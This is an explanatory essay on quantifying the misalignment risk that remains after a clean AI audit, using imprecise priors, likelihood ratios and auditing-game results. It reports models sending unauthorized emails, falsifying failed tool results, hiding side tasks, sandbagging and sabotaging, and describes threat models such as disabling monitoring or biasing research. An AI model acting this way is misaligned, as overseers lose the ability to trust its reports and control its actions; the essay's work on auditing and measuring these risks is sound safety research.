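# Imprecise priors and sensitivity analysis when reporting residual AI misalignment risk

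## The probability of misalignment that remains after a clean audit

An alignment audit examines an AI model for signs that it pursues goals its developer did not intend. Auditors test the model in simulated situations and read logs of its use. Some also study its internal computations, which is called interpretability. Audits can miss misalignment, so some probability of it remains even after an audit finds none.

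The probability of misalignment that remains after a clean audit depends partly on the audit and partly on the probability of misalignment beforehand, which statisticians call the prior. Informed people disagree about the prior by factors of a hundred or more, and a single clean result does little to narrow the disagreement. When nobody can defend a single prior, an analyst can use a set of them, called an imprecise prior. Sensitivity analysis measures how much a calculated result changes when one of its inputs changes. A developer can use both to report the uncertainty that remains after an audit.

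### What auditors look for, and what "clean" means

A probability of misalignment must refer to a proposition about one model that is either true or false. The everyday sense of "misalignment" is too broad for this, because it covers anything from a chatbot that flatters its users to a system that sabotages its owners. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026, which assesses the company's model Claude Opus 4.6, has a usable proposition. It concentrates on "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", the possibility that the model is consistently motivated, across a wide range of ordinary interactions, by goals that could lead it to commit potentially catastrophic sabotage. Such a model might routinely check whether a high-stakes task gave it a chance to disable its monitoring. It might also bias its research results slightly, time after time, until the company trusted a safeguard that the model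 could later exploit.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 uses a broader definition, in which misalignment is a property of a specific computation in a given context, whether or not anyone can observe it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this definition in *Anthropic Risk Report* with approval and some nitpicks. Current models are already misaligned in some known ways under this definition, so the probability that a model is "misaligned" at all would be close to one and of no use. The proposition therefore has to specify how severe and how widespread the misalignment is. One of the report's eight claims, for example, is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely. From here on, "misaligned" means that a model has one stated, severe property of this sort.

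An audit is clean if the auditors looked for a stated kind of misalignment and reported none, even if they found other problems. Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 using simulated scenarios, interpretability work, monitoring of pilot use and outside testing. The assessors saw the model send unauthorized emails to get tasks done and falsify the results of tools that had failed. They also found it better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed when a prompt told it to. But they found no evidence of dangerous coherent misaligned goals, so the audit was clean with respect to that property. Anthropic itself considers its case weaker for the absence of a dangerous goal that appears only in a few narrow situations. The strength of the evidence from a single audit can therefore differ even between closely related properties.

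CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* also points out that a model open to any user, prompt or tool is hard to test exhaustively, and that it may behave differently when it has reason to believe it is being tested. The second problem is worse for an audit because more testing of the same kind does not remove it. Anthropic encountered a mild case of incomplete testing with Opus 4.6, when Vending-Bench 2, a test not designed to measure alignment, revealed some slightly worrying behaviour that the core assessment had not led the company to expect.

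### Residual probability and residual risk

The residual misalignment probability, r, is the probability that the model has the stated property, given the clean audit. Residual risk combines r with the probability and size of the harm if the model is misaligned and the developer deploys it.

Safety engineers have long distinguished risk from the probability of harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives the standard definition of risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and its severity. Residual risk is what remains after engineers have removed the hazards they can and reduced the others. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. Anthropic's August report splits risk similarly, into the probability that a kind of misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that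 safeguards fail to stop. Mowshowitz calls this an accounting identity, true if one could measure the parts.

Splitting the risk into factors shows which one an audit changes. A clean audit lowers r because it adds to what is known about the model, while the model and its surroundings stay the same. Better monitoring that stops half of the remaining harm halves the third factor and leaves r unchanged. The same r can also correspond to very different levels of risk. A 1% chance of misalignment is less worrying in a model that drafts letters than in one that edits its successor's training code.

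Published assessments sometimes depend on the other factors more than a quick reading suggests. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) were only "moderately confident" that the model Claude Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals. They still rated the risk of sabotage very low because they also considered the safeguards around the model and its limited ability to carry out complex sabotage undetected. The February 2026 report uses "very low" both for the chance that Opus 4.6 has dangerous coherent goals and for the overall risk of catastrophic sabotage. A reader who mistakes the overall risk for the chance of dangerous goals will attribute to the audit a reduction in risk that came from the safeguards.

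### Bayes' rule in odds form

Four quantities are enough to calculate r.

- The prior, p, is the probability that the model is misaligned in the stated way, before anyone counts the audit result.
- The miss rate, m, is the probability that the audit comes out clean when the model is misaligned.
- The false-alarm rate, f, is the probability that the audit reports misalignment when there is none. An audit of a sound model therefore comes out clean with probability 1 − f.
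- The likelihood ratio, L, is m/(1 − f). It compares how often misaligned models pass with how often sound ones do.

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possibility after a clean result:

P(misaligned, given clean) = m × p / P(clean)

P(not misaligned, given clean) = (1 − f) × (1 − p) / P(clean)

The left side of the first line is r, and the left side of the second is 1 − r. P(clean) is the overall probability of a clean result, and it is awkward, because it mixes all the other quantities together. Dividing the first line by the second gets rid of it:

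r/(1 − r) = m/(1 − f) × p/(1 − p) = L × p/(1 − p)

Odds are a probability divided by its complement, so the equation means that a clean audit multiplies the odds of misalignment by L. Dividing the new odds by one plus those odds converts them back into a probability. When p and r are both small, they nearly equal their odds, so r is roughly L times p.

An L of 1 means that a clean result doesn't change the probability of misalignment, and an L near 0 means that it is strong evidence against misalignment. The false-alarm rate belongs in the formula even though no alarm went off. An audit that flags 90% of models, regardless of whether they are misaligned, catches 90% of the misaligned ones. But m and 1 − f are both 0.1, so L is 1 and a pass provides no evidence. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposed protocol for auditing AI agents, calls for a false-flag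 rate beside any measured detection rate because an instrument that flags everything has a perfect detection rate.

The formula keeps the audit (L) and the prior (p) in separate factors, so the same L can lead to very different conclusions depending on p. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) provides real numbers to illustrate this, though its auditors examined records of research work, some of them deliberately sabotaged, rather than models. The researchers told human auditors to start from a 50% chance of sabotage. The auditors flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged cases and 17 of 49 benign ones. If those rates held in a population where 1% of cases involved sabotage, only 1.6% of flags would be correct.

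The auditors passed 25 of the 55 sabotaged cases and 32 of the 49 benign ones, so L for a pass is about 0.70. A pass therefore lowers the probability of sabotage from 50% to 41%, or from 1% to 0.7%. According to the paper, a different prior could also change how auditors behave, so L may change with p. Even so, nearly all of the difference between 41% and 0.7% comes from the priors.

### What belongs in the prior

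The prior is the probability of misalignment before counting the audit result, but it can draw on other evidence. Anthropic's February report doesn't state Bayes' rule, but its argument about Opus 4.6 has the same parts. Its first claim is a prior expressed in words: any model trained under the company's current practices is "relatively unlikely" to have dangerous coherent goals. The second is that the audit was clean. The third, that the model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from this kind of assessment, amounts to a low miss rate.

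Anthropic supports the first claim with three kinds of evidence. Earlier and similar models had been widely used without warning signs. The training tasks seemed too narrow to reward power-seeking. And the company's researchers found it laborious to build misaligned models on purpose. In one study, they needed intensive extra training to stop a model from readily revealing the objective they had given it.

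All of this can go into p, as long as it is not counted again in L. But the absence of warning signs in earlier models is itself a kind of clean audit and has its own miss rate. Anthropic concedes that a model could in principle decide it must not be caught and behave well for months after release, though it finds this very unlikely at present. Anyone who takes that possibility more seriously will start from a higher prior and also assume a higher miss rate, so the disagreement enters the calculation twice.

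### An invented example

Suppose a developer audits a model for a specified, severe kind of misalignment and finds no evidence of it. This example is invented to show how the calculation works, and its numbers are not estimates for any real system.

| Input in the invented example | Lowest | Central | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, p | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Miss rate, m | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
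| False-alarm rate, f | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The highest prior is 300 times the lowest, roughly matching the breadth of disagreement that makes the problem hard. How to justify that interval, or another set of priors, is a separate question. The highest miss rate is seven times the lowest because detection rates measured on test models rarely transfer exactly to real ones.

In the central case, the likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.95, or 0.316, and the prior odds are 0.03/0.97, or 0.0309. Their product, 0.00977, is the posterior odds, so the posterior probability is r = 0.00977/1.00977, or 0.97%.

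Of 10,000 hypothetical models like this one, 300 are misaligned and 9,700 are not. The audit passes 90 of the 300 and 9,215 of the 9,700, so 90 of the 9,305 models that pass, or 0.97%, are misaligned. A clean audit therefore lowers the probability of misalignment from about 1 in 33 to about 1 in 103. This threefold reduction is a real but modest improvement, smaller than one might expect from an audit that catches 70% of misaligned models.

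### The trouble with a single figure, or a single word

Suppose the invented developer publishes only the figure "0.97%". A reader cannot tell whether it came from a 3% prior and the audit above, a 0.97% prior and a useless audit (L = 1), or a 50% prior and an audit that misses fewer than one misaligned model in a hundred. These are very different grounds for confidence, and a reader with a different prior cannot substitute it. If the developer also published L, the reader could at least multiply it by their own prior odds.

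A verbal rating leaves out more, because it doesn't give the prior, the strength of the evidence, or even a number to dispute. The same rating can also cover different levels of risk. Anthropic kept the rating "very low" for its model Claude Mythos Preview while stating that the risk was higher than before, and changed it to "low" only in August 2026, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

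There are fair reasons to report the remaining risk in words rather than numbers. A figure with two decimal places suggests a precision that nobody has. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the alignment tests. Feakins and colleagues find that the vast majority of analyses in alignment safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy) are qualitative, and they accept qualitative argument as legitimate.

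But the lack of settled methods is also a reason to show how an estimate was reached. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment, and outsiders often have little else to go on. The evaluation group METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on the company's internal version of its August report. Reviewers in that position can question a prior or a miss rate only if the report states it.

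A developer who doesn't know the prior has two main options for publishing numbers. The first is to update every prior that seems reasonable on the same audit and report the lowest and highest r that result, which statisticians call robust Bayesian analysis. The second is to report sensitivities, or how far r moves as each input goes from its lowest to its highest value, so that readers can see whether they disagree about the prior or about the audit.

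A range of probabilities or a sensitivity analysis could be honest and still not help anyone decide whether to deploy. With priors 300 times apart, the range after the audit may do little more than repeat the disagreement in smaller numbers, and a sensitivity analysis may only confirm what everyone suspected, that the prior matters most. Whoever decides on deployment needs to know whether r, the probability of misalignment that remains after the audit, is above or below the level at which deploying becomes worse than holding back. Even a wide range answers that if all of it lies on one side of the level, whereas a much narrower range that includes the level does not.

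## Choosing a set of priors

Robust Bayesian analysis starts from a set of priors. *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Berger, 1994) describes it as "the study of the sensitivity of Bayesian answers to uncertain inputs". The prior is the input people worry about most, and it is the subject of Berger's earlier *Robust Bayesian analysis* (1990). *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness* (Pericchi, 1998) calls the prior the weakest link in Bayesian reasoning, or at least the link that looks weakest. It adds that imprecision in the model of the data, which for an audit means the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, typically matters more.

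If the gap between the lowest and highest results is small, the choice of prior hardly matters, and statisticians such as Bose, in *Bayesian robustness with shape-constrained priors and mixture priors*, call the result robust. By Berger's strict standard, quoted by Lavine (1987) in *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics*, a statistical answer is good only if any reasonable prior and any reasonable model of the data would give roughly the same answer. A residual misalignment probability that starts from priors 300 times apart will usually fail that test, in which case the range itself is the result.

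Peter Walley's book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) gave sets of probabilities a larger role. In Walley's theory, a set can be the whole of what someone believes, whereas Berger's kind of analyst uses a set because of doubts about which prior to pick. Pericchi credits Walley with proving that a person's choices can be coherent, meaning that they don't contradict one another, even if the person never makes arbitrarily fine distinctions between probabilities. Lacking an exact prior therefore doesn't by itself make someone irrational.

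### One person's uncertainty, or several people's disagreement

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives a simple example of incomplete knowledge. An observer sees three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The other three are hidden, so the observer can only place the chance of rolling a star in an interval from 1/6 to 4/6.

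People can have an interval of probabilities instead of a single number for different reasons. The statistician I. J. Good held that most subjective probabilities belong only to some interval of values. Many readers take him to mean that an exact number exists in a person's mind but introspection can't fully reveal it. The philosopher Isaac Levi thought that people who knew their own beliefs perfectly could still decline to give a number, because the evidence would make any number "unwarranted and arbitrary". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* on theories of imprecise belief describes both views. Careful questioning could narrow Good's kind of interval, but only more evidence could narrow Levi's.

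A set of priors can also describe a disagreement between people. Suppose that in the invented example three advisers put the prior at 0.1%, 3% and 30%, each without hesitation. The interval from 0.1% to 30% then reflects which advisers the developer asked, rather than any one person's uncertainty. Asking a fourth adviser can only widen the interval or leave it unchanged, whereas one person's interval should tend to shrink as evidence comes in.

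The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a set of probabilities to a committee, each member with an exact opinion, that collectively represents one person's beliefs. When the members are real advisers, the interval may include probabilities that none of them holds. Levi would still include these, because he counts every weighted average of two probabilities as a possible way to settle the conflict for someone torn between them, and the averages of 0.1% and 30% fill the whole interval between them. Including them doesn't change the reported range for a yes/no property. A higher prior always gives a higher r after the same audit, so the lowest and highest priors determine the range.

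The arithmetic is the same whether the set of priors represents one person's uncertainty or several people's disagreement, but the resulting range means different things. If the range after the audit goes up to 12%, either the analyst cannot rule out 12% or the most worried adviser has concluded 12%, so readers need to know whether the range represents uncertainty or disagreement.

They also need to know whether anyone believes the endpoints. Robust Bayesians usually want each prior in the set to be one that a sensible person could hold. Others judge the set only as a whole, and Pericchi describes their aim as "a reasonable class of priors and not a class of reasonable priors". The vacuous prior, the set of all probabilities from 0 to 1, is of this second kind. It is meant to express complete ignorance, so it includes certainty that the model is misaligned, even if no adviser believes that.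 The robust Bayesian standard works better for a report that other people have to check, because critics can question a prior that somebody is prepared to defend.

### Four kinds of set

Pericchi lists four things that Berger looked for in a set of priors. The set should be easy to elicit and interpret, easy to compute with, big enough to reflect the real uncertainty, and extensible to problems with many unknowns. Whether a model has one stated property is a single unknown with two possible answers, so each prior is one number and the computation is trivial. The set still has to be big enough and easy for people to understand.

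The plain interval contains every prior between two stated endpoints:

a ≤ p ≤ b

The invented example uses a plain interval, with a = 0.001 and b = 0.30. A plain interval suits cases where the endpoints come from identifiable people or arguments and nobody favours a particular value between them. It is the easiest set to explain and to attack, because two numbers define it completely.

An epsilon-contamination set starts from one base prior and allows for some error in it. In the version by Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, the base keeps most of the weight and another prior, the "contamination", gets the rest. If p₀ is the base and e is the amount of error that the analyst thinks possible, the set contains every

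p = (1 − e) × p₀ + e × q

where q can be any probability from 0 to 1. For a yes/no property this is only another interval. With a base of 0.03 and e = 0.1, p is 0.027 + 0.1q, so it runs from 2.7% (q = 0) to 12.7% (q = 1). The central audit in the invented example multiplies the odds by 0.316, which turns that into a range for r of 0.87% to 4.4%. The base prior alone gave 0.97%.

This kind of set suits an analyst who has a considered estimate and wants to allow for the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong. When the base is small, as it usually will be here, the set extends much further above the base than below it. In the example, giving 10% of the weight to an arbitrary prior can more than quadruple the base of 3% but can reduce it by only a tenth. The set therefore can't represent the view that 3% may be far too high. Extending it down to the example's lowest prior of 0.1% would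 require an e of about 0.97, which would also extend it up to 97%. Berger and Berliner also considered sets that restrict the contamination, for instance to distributions with a single peak. A restriction on shape isn't meaningful for a yes/no property, but the analyst can cap q instead. A cap of 0.5 lowers the top of the set from 12.7% to 7.7%.

A density-ratio set puts limits on relative weights. In general, the analyst gives each possible value θ of the unknown a weight w(θ) between a lower and an upper limit:

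l(θ) ≤ w(θ) ≤ u(θ)

The weights need not add up to one, since dividing each by their total turns them into probabilities. With only two possibilities, the limits on the weights set a lowest and a highest value for the odds. Suppose the weights on "misaligned" and "not misaligned" can each be anything from their base value to ten times it. The odds can then be up to ten times lower or higher than the base odds. If the base probability of misalignment is 3%, the priors range from 0.31% to 23.6%.

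Pericchi warns that the limits can be very hard to assess in general. For a yes/no property, though, people can estimate the factor by which the base odds could be wrong. The density-ratio set suits such multiplicative disagreements, and it allows equally for a base that is too high or too low. It also fits Bayes' rule in odds form, because an audit with a known L multiplies the lowest and highest odds by the same number. Odds that were 100 times apart before the audit are still 100 times apart after it.

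The last kind of set comes from a few stated probabilities, or quantiles. The analyst divides the possible values of the unknown into regions and bounds the probability of each:

αᵢ ≤ P(θ is in region i) ≤ βᵢ

For a yes/no property, this is just the plain interval. It becomes useful when misalignment comes in degrees. An engineer might be willing to state only the probability that a model misbehaves in fewer than one task in a thousand. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) applies these sets to safety-critical software, including the protection systems of nuclear power plants. The assessor states probabilities only for ranges supported by strong evidence, such as a long record of successful operation elsewhere or the quality of the development process.

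The drawback is that many different priors fit a few stated probabilities. Pericchi notes that these include "very wild priors", because all the probability within a region can sit on a single point. Salako and Muhammad derive worst-case priors of this kind, which they present as a cautious reading of the evidence rather than as anyone's actual beliefs. They also find that no prior is the worst for every purpose. A prior that gives the most pessimistic answer about future failures may not give the most pessimistic bound on the failure rate. For a yes/no property, though, the highest prior is always the most pessimistic.

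### Justifying the endpoints

Since all four kinds of set become intervals for a yes/no property, the choice among them matters less than the reasons for the endpoints.

Each endpoint needs a named person who holds it or an argument that leads to it. In the invented example, someone has to explain why severe misalignment might be as rare as one in a thousand among models like this one, and why it might be as common as three in ten. A general argument is seldom enough, because someone still has to attach a number to it and defend that number. Anthropic's reasons for calling dangerous goals "relatively unlikely" in its February 2026 report bear on the low end of a set, but that phrase could mean 0.1% or 20%.

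Asking people for one number each may also miss what they think. Lohn proposes also asking how strong the evidence is for the proposition and how strong it is against, and treating the remainder as ignorance. An expert who says "25%" might mean that the evidence is complete and splits 0.25 for and 0.75 against. Another expert might say "25%" after assigning 0.001 to the evidence for, 0.003 to the evidence against and 0.996 to ignorance, because 0.001 is a quarter of the 0.004 assigned to evidence. The first expert has an exact prior, while the second has an interval from 0.1% to 99.7%, which is close to the vacuous prior.

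These answers can define one person's set of priors. The lower endpoint is the evidence for a claim, and the upper is one minus the evidence against it. Lohn cautions that this reading can stop being valid once an analyst combines answers from experts who disagree. People also have much less practice at answering such questions than at estimating probabilities.

The developer should fix the endpoints before anyone sees the audit result, because it will be tempted to adjust them afterwards. With the central audit in the invented example, lowering the highest prior from 30% to 14% is enough to bring the top of the range for r below 5%, and a developer who knows the audit was clean can easily find reasons why 30% was always too high. A dated record of the endpoints and the reasons for them removes most of the opportunity to make such changes.

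The endpoints must also refer to the same event as the audit. A prior for "the model sometimes deceives users" is no use for an audit that looked for a persistent plan to sabotage the model's developer. Advisers must also have the same severity in mind. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of a robot that knocks over a vase, which leaves things worse than if nobody had deployed the robot but is hardly a catastrophe. An adviser thinking of the vase will give a much higher prior than one thinking of a catastrophe, and the interval between their priors would come from a misunderstanding about which event they were judging.

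Finally, the prior must leave out any evidence that the audit will count. Suppose an adviser starts at 3%, hears informally that the audit's tests came out clean, and revises the estimate to 0.97%. If the analyst records 0.97% as the adviser's prior and then applies the audit, r comes out at 0.31% because the same clean result has reduced the odds twice.

This rule is hard to follow because the people who know most about a model have usually watched its early tests. The developer can ask them for a prior before testing starts, or ask what evidence each estimate reflects and leave that evidence out when updating on the audit. Outside advisers are less likely to have seen the results, but they know less about the training.

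### Forecasts of catastrophe are not priors about a model

It would be a mistake to use the two published probabilities at the start of Lohn's brief as priors for an audit. A group of "skeptics" put the likelihood of an AI-induced existential catastrophe at 0.001, and a "concerned" group put it at 0.25, which is 250 times higher. Later in the brief, the 0.25 appears as a probability of "AI-induced extinction by 2100". The two numbers resemble the endpoints of the invented example only by coincidence.

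They come from Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study. The researchers recruited 22 people, eleven skeptical of AI risk and eleven concerned about it, for eight weeks of reading and discussion in April and May 2023. The skeptics were nine "superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records, and two experts in the field. The concerned group were all experts in the field. At the start, the median forecast was 0.10% among the skeptics and 25% among the concerned.

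The forecast event was an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. This is a wider category than extinction because it includes an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world economy or the human population stays below a very low level for at least a million years. The "extinction" in the brief is therefore a slightly different event, and a prior about one model would concern a very different one. A single model might be severely misaligned and cause no catastrophe, because it is too weak or its developer watches it closely. A catastrophe might also come from some other system, decades from now, even if the audited model is sound. The forecast therefore can't be used as either a lower or an upper limit for the prior.

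Within the study, the size of the disagreement depended heavily on the event being forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a broader group of severe outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in population and very low well-being. The medians were 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group, a factor of about 1.3, compared with 250 on the narrower question. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (80,000 Hours, 2024) reports that in the institute's earlier tournament, AI experts put the chance of AI-caused human extinction by 2100 at 3% and superforecasters put it at 0.38%, a factor of about eight. The participants were not the same, so the comparison with the later study is loose, but a factor of disagreement found on one question should not be applied to another.

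The researchers deliberately chose participants to form two groups that disagreed strongly, so the gap between the groups doesn't measure how far apart informed people typically are. The figures 0.10% and 25% are also group medians, so a range with those endpoints would leave out the most confident skeptics and the most worried members of the concerned group.

The study is still useful for choosing a set of priors, because it suggests that a few meetings are unlikely to bring a developer's advisers to a single prior. After eight weeks, and a median of 80 hours' work among the skeptics and 31 among the concerned, the groups' medians had moved only to 0.12% and 20% respectively. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and bring the groups closer together,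 but they expected one of the best to close only about 5% of the gap.

Even the small movement in forecasts had mixed causes. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three attributed the change to growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public. That attention has little to do with whether any particular model is misaligned, which is another reason to record what each prior takes into account.

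### How wide the set should be

A narrow set of priors gives a narrow range for r but needs stronger assumptions. The economist Charles Manski calls this trade-off the "law of decreasing credibility", meaning that a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger. The sets built so far from the invented example illustrate this trade-off, because each set in the table contains the one above it.

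| What somebody has to defend | Set of priors |
|---|---|
| The prior is exactly 3% | 3% |
| The 3% estimate deserves nine tenths of the weight | 2.7% to 12.7% |
| The odds implied by 3% are right to within a factor of ten | 0.31% to 23.6% |
| No reasonable prior is below 0.1% or above 30% | 0.1% to 30% |
| Nothing | 0% to 100% |

Few people would defend the top row. Nobody could object to the bottom row, but the audit doesn't narrow its range, which is still 0% to 100%. Pericchi grants that conclusions that hold under every possible prior are compelling, but says they rarely exist.

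Much smaller sets can have the same fault. *Brittleness and Bayesian Inference*, a technical report from Los Alamos National Laboratory, discusses a proof that a seemingly natural set of priors can allow almost any answer. The report attributes the problem to the priors that produce the extreme results, not to a failure of Bayesian inference itself. For a yes/no property, such priors are at least easy to find because they are the two endpoints, and the analyst can ask directly whether anyone holds them.

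When a set of priors is too narrow, readers whose priors fall outside it see a reassuring range with no sign that it doesn't apply to them. The weakness of a set that is too wide is visible to everyone, which is a reason to lean towards wider sets, especially at the upper end. Salako and Muhammad distinguish robust analysis, which reports both ends of the range and treats the gap as a measure of robustness, from conservative analysis, which checks only whether the worst value is acceptable. Someone deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy will often care mostly about the worst value, in which case the highest prior deserves the most scrutiny.

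A developer can also avoid commitment by widening the set of priors at both endpoints until the report excludes nothing, and can present this as humility. Publishing results for several nested sets makes this harder. A reader who accepts giving 3% nine tenths of the weight can use the resulting range for r, 0.87% to 4.4%. A reader who rejects that assumption can move down the table to the first one they accept. The developer has to state which row its own case relies on.

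## Putting bounds on how much a clean audit shows

The likelihood ratio L depends on the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, and a real audit reveals neither, because nobody learns whether the auditors were right. Researchers therefore estimate these rates with auditing games, in which one team trains some models to misbehave and prepares others without the flaw, and a second team audits them all without knowing which are which. The share of flawed models that pass estimates the miss rate, m, and the share of sound models that the auditors flag estimates the false-alarm rate, f.

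### Three successes in three trials

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a lightweight version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. The researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it. Two other versions had no sabotage training. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts, and a human auditor then had two hours to judge which of the five models were saboteurs. The auditor classified all five correctly, putting the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

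The observed miss rate is zero out of three and the observed false-alarm rate is zero out of two, but samples this small are compatible with much worse audits. If an audit detects a fraction d of models like these, it catches three out of three with probability d³. That is 73% for an audit with d = 0.9 and still 12.5% for one with d = 0.5. The usual exact method for a 95% range keeps every value of d that would give a result at least this good more than 2.5% of the time. The lower bound is therefore where

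d³ = 0.025, so d = 0.29

A detection rate as low as 29%, or a miss rate of about 0.7, is compatible with a perfect score. An analyst who cares only about the lower bound can put the whole 5% there, which raises the bound to 37%. The same calculation for the two benign models gives (1 − f)² = 0.025, so the false-alarm rate f could be as high as 0.84.

Longer runs of successes would lower the upper bound on the miss rate, but slowly. The auditors would have to find 11 planted models out of 11 to bring it below 0.3, and 36 out of 36 to bring it below 0.1. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes recruiting enough expert human auditors for meaningful statistics as "near-impossible", partly because an auditor who knows the answer can't play the same game again.

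The figures also apply only to the procedure that produced them. In the sabotage game, the automated agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid it. The human found that evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. If a developer later drops the human review to save time, the three-out-of-three result no longer applies.

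### What counts as a trial

In the auditing game described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective involving reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing what the developer wanted. This gives a 95% range of 19% to 99% for how often such teams would succeed with that model. Because all four teams examined the same model, the experiment provides only one data point on how many different misaligned models an audit would catch.

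Anthropic gave the same game to an AI investigator, which succeeded in 13% of attempts, or 42% when the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and combined their findings. Interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were key to winning, so an auditor without them should expect a higher miss rate. Researchers can repeat the game with an automated auditor as often as they like, which would make these percentages more precise, but only for this model. The researchers had also used this game while developing the investigator, which may have raised its success rate.

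A different Anthropic agent, which looks for many kinds of bad behaviour at once, found seven of ten different planted behaviours. The 95% range for its miss rate is 0.07 to 0.65. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, one of the three misses was a form of research sandbagging that could be mistaken for ordinary lack of ability. Anthropic considers that failure relevant to the risks it worries about most.

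The largest set of trials comes from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which planted 14 behaviours in models, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, using two training methods for each. It then used two further methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models in all. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best additional tool, which uses another model to write varied openings for the audited model to continue.

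Each of those percentages comes from 896 runs. If the runs were independent, the sampling error on the 58.0% would be about three percentage points either way. But the runs cover 14 behaviours in one base model, and the success rate varied by much more than three points between kinds of model. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% for models with the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for those with the hardest. On the hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

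The success rate also depended on the kind of flaw. Some investigators could read transcripts from Petri, the automated testing agent that Anthropic also uses in its audits. They identified a tendency to defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for investigators using chat alone. For a hidden concern with animal welfare, the transcripts reduced the successes from 60 to 37. An average over all 14 behaviours is therefore a poor estimate of m for a specific kind of misalignment.

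AuditBench also counted a run as a failure if the investigator noticed something wrong but did not name the planted behaviour in any of its ten guesses. A real audit with the same findings might not have been reported as clean, so the failure rate in AuditBench may overstate m. However, the investigator could make ten guesses without penalty, an advantage that real auditors lack.

### False alarms

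AuditBench can't provide a false-alarm rate because every model in it has a planted flaw. The few experiments with sound models gave very different results.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game the UK AI Security Institute ran about sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities during tests. One team prepared two sandbagging models and three benign ones. To confuse the auditors, it gave two of the benign models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages. In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They caught one sandbagger but flagged all three benign models. They missed the other sandbagger, Cedar, and concluded in their report that it was "the only model that should be deployed".

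In the second phase, the auditors could also train the models on correct answers and see whether their scores jumped. This helped them catch Cedar and clear one benign model, but they lost confidence in their correct verdict on the other sandbagger. The miss rate was still one in two, and the false-alarm rate was two in three. At face value, that gives an L of 0.5/0.33, or 1.5, so a pass would raise the probability of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues warn that they have too few models to estimate such rates, and ordinary sound models are not built to look suspicious. Still, L can exceed 1 when auditors mistake harmless oddities for the flaw and the flawed model does not stand out.

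The table gives the exact 95% ranges for the experiments with separate planted models or behaviours and small counts.

| Experiment | Flawed found | Range for m | Sound flagged | Range for f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treutlein and colleagues, agent plus human | 3 of 3 | 0 to 0.71 | 0 of 2 | 0 to 0.84 |
| Anthropic, broad testing agent | 7 of 10 | 0.07 to 0.65 | – | – |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 1 of 2 | 0.01 to 0.99 | 3 of 3 | 0.29 to 1 |
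| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | 1 of 2 | 0.01 to 0.99 | 2 of 3 | 0.09 to 0.99 |

Another difficulty in measuring f is that researchers can plant a flaw in a model but can't guarantee that a model has none. In another Anthropic study, four models became misaligned through realistic variants of the company's training. The audit method rated all four as less aligned than their baselines, and a brief manual review found highly concerning deception in each. But the reviewers also found concerning behaviour, to a lesser degree, in all four baseline models, and Anthropic attributes this to how it trained them. Whether these count as four false alarms depends on how bad the behaviour must be before the auditors report it.

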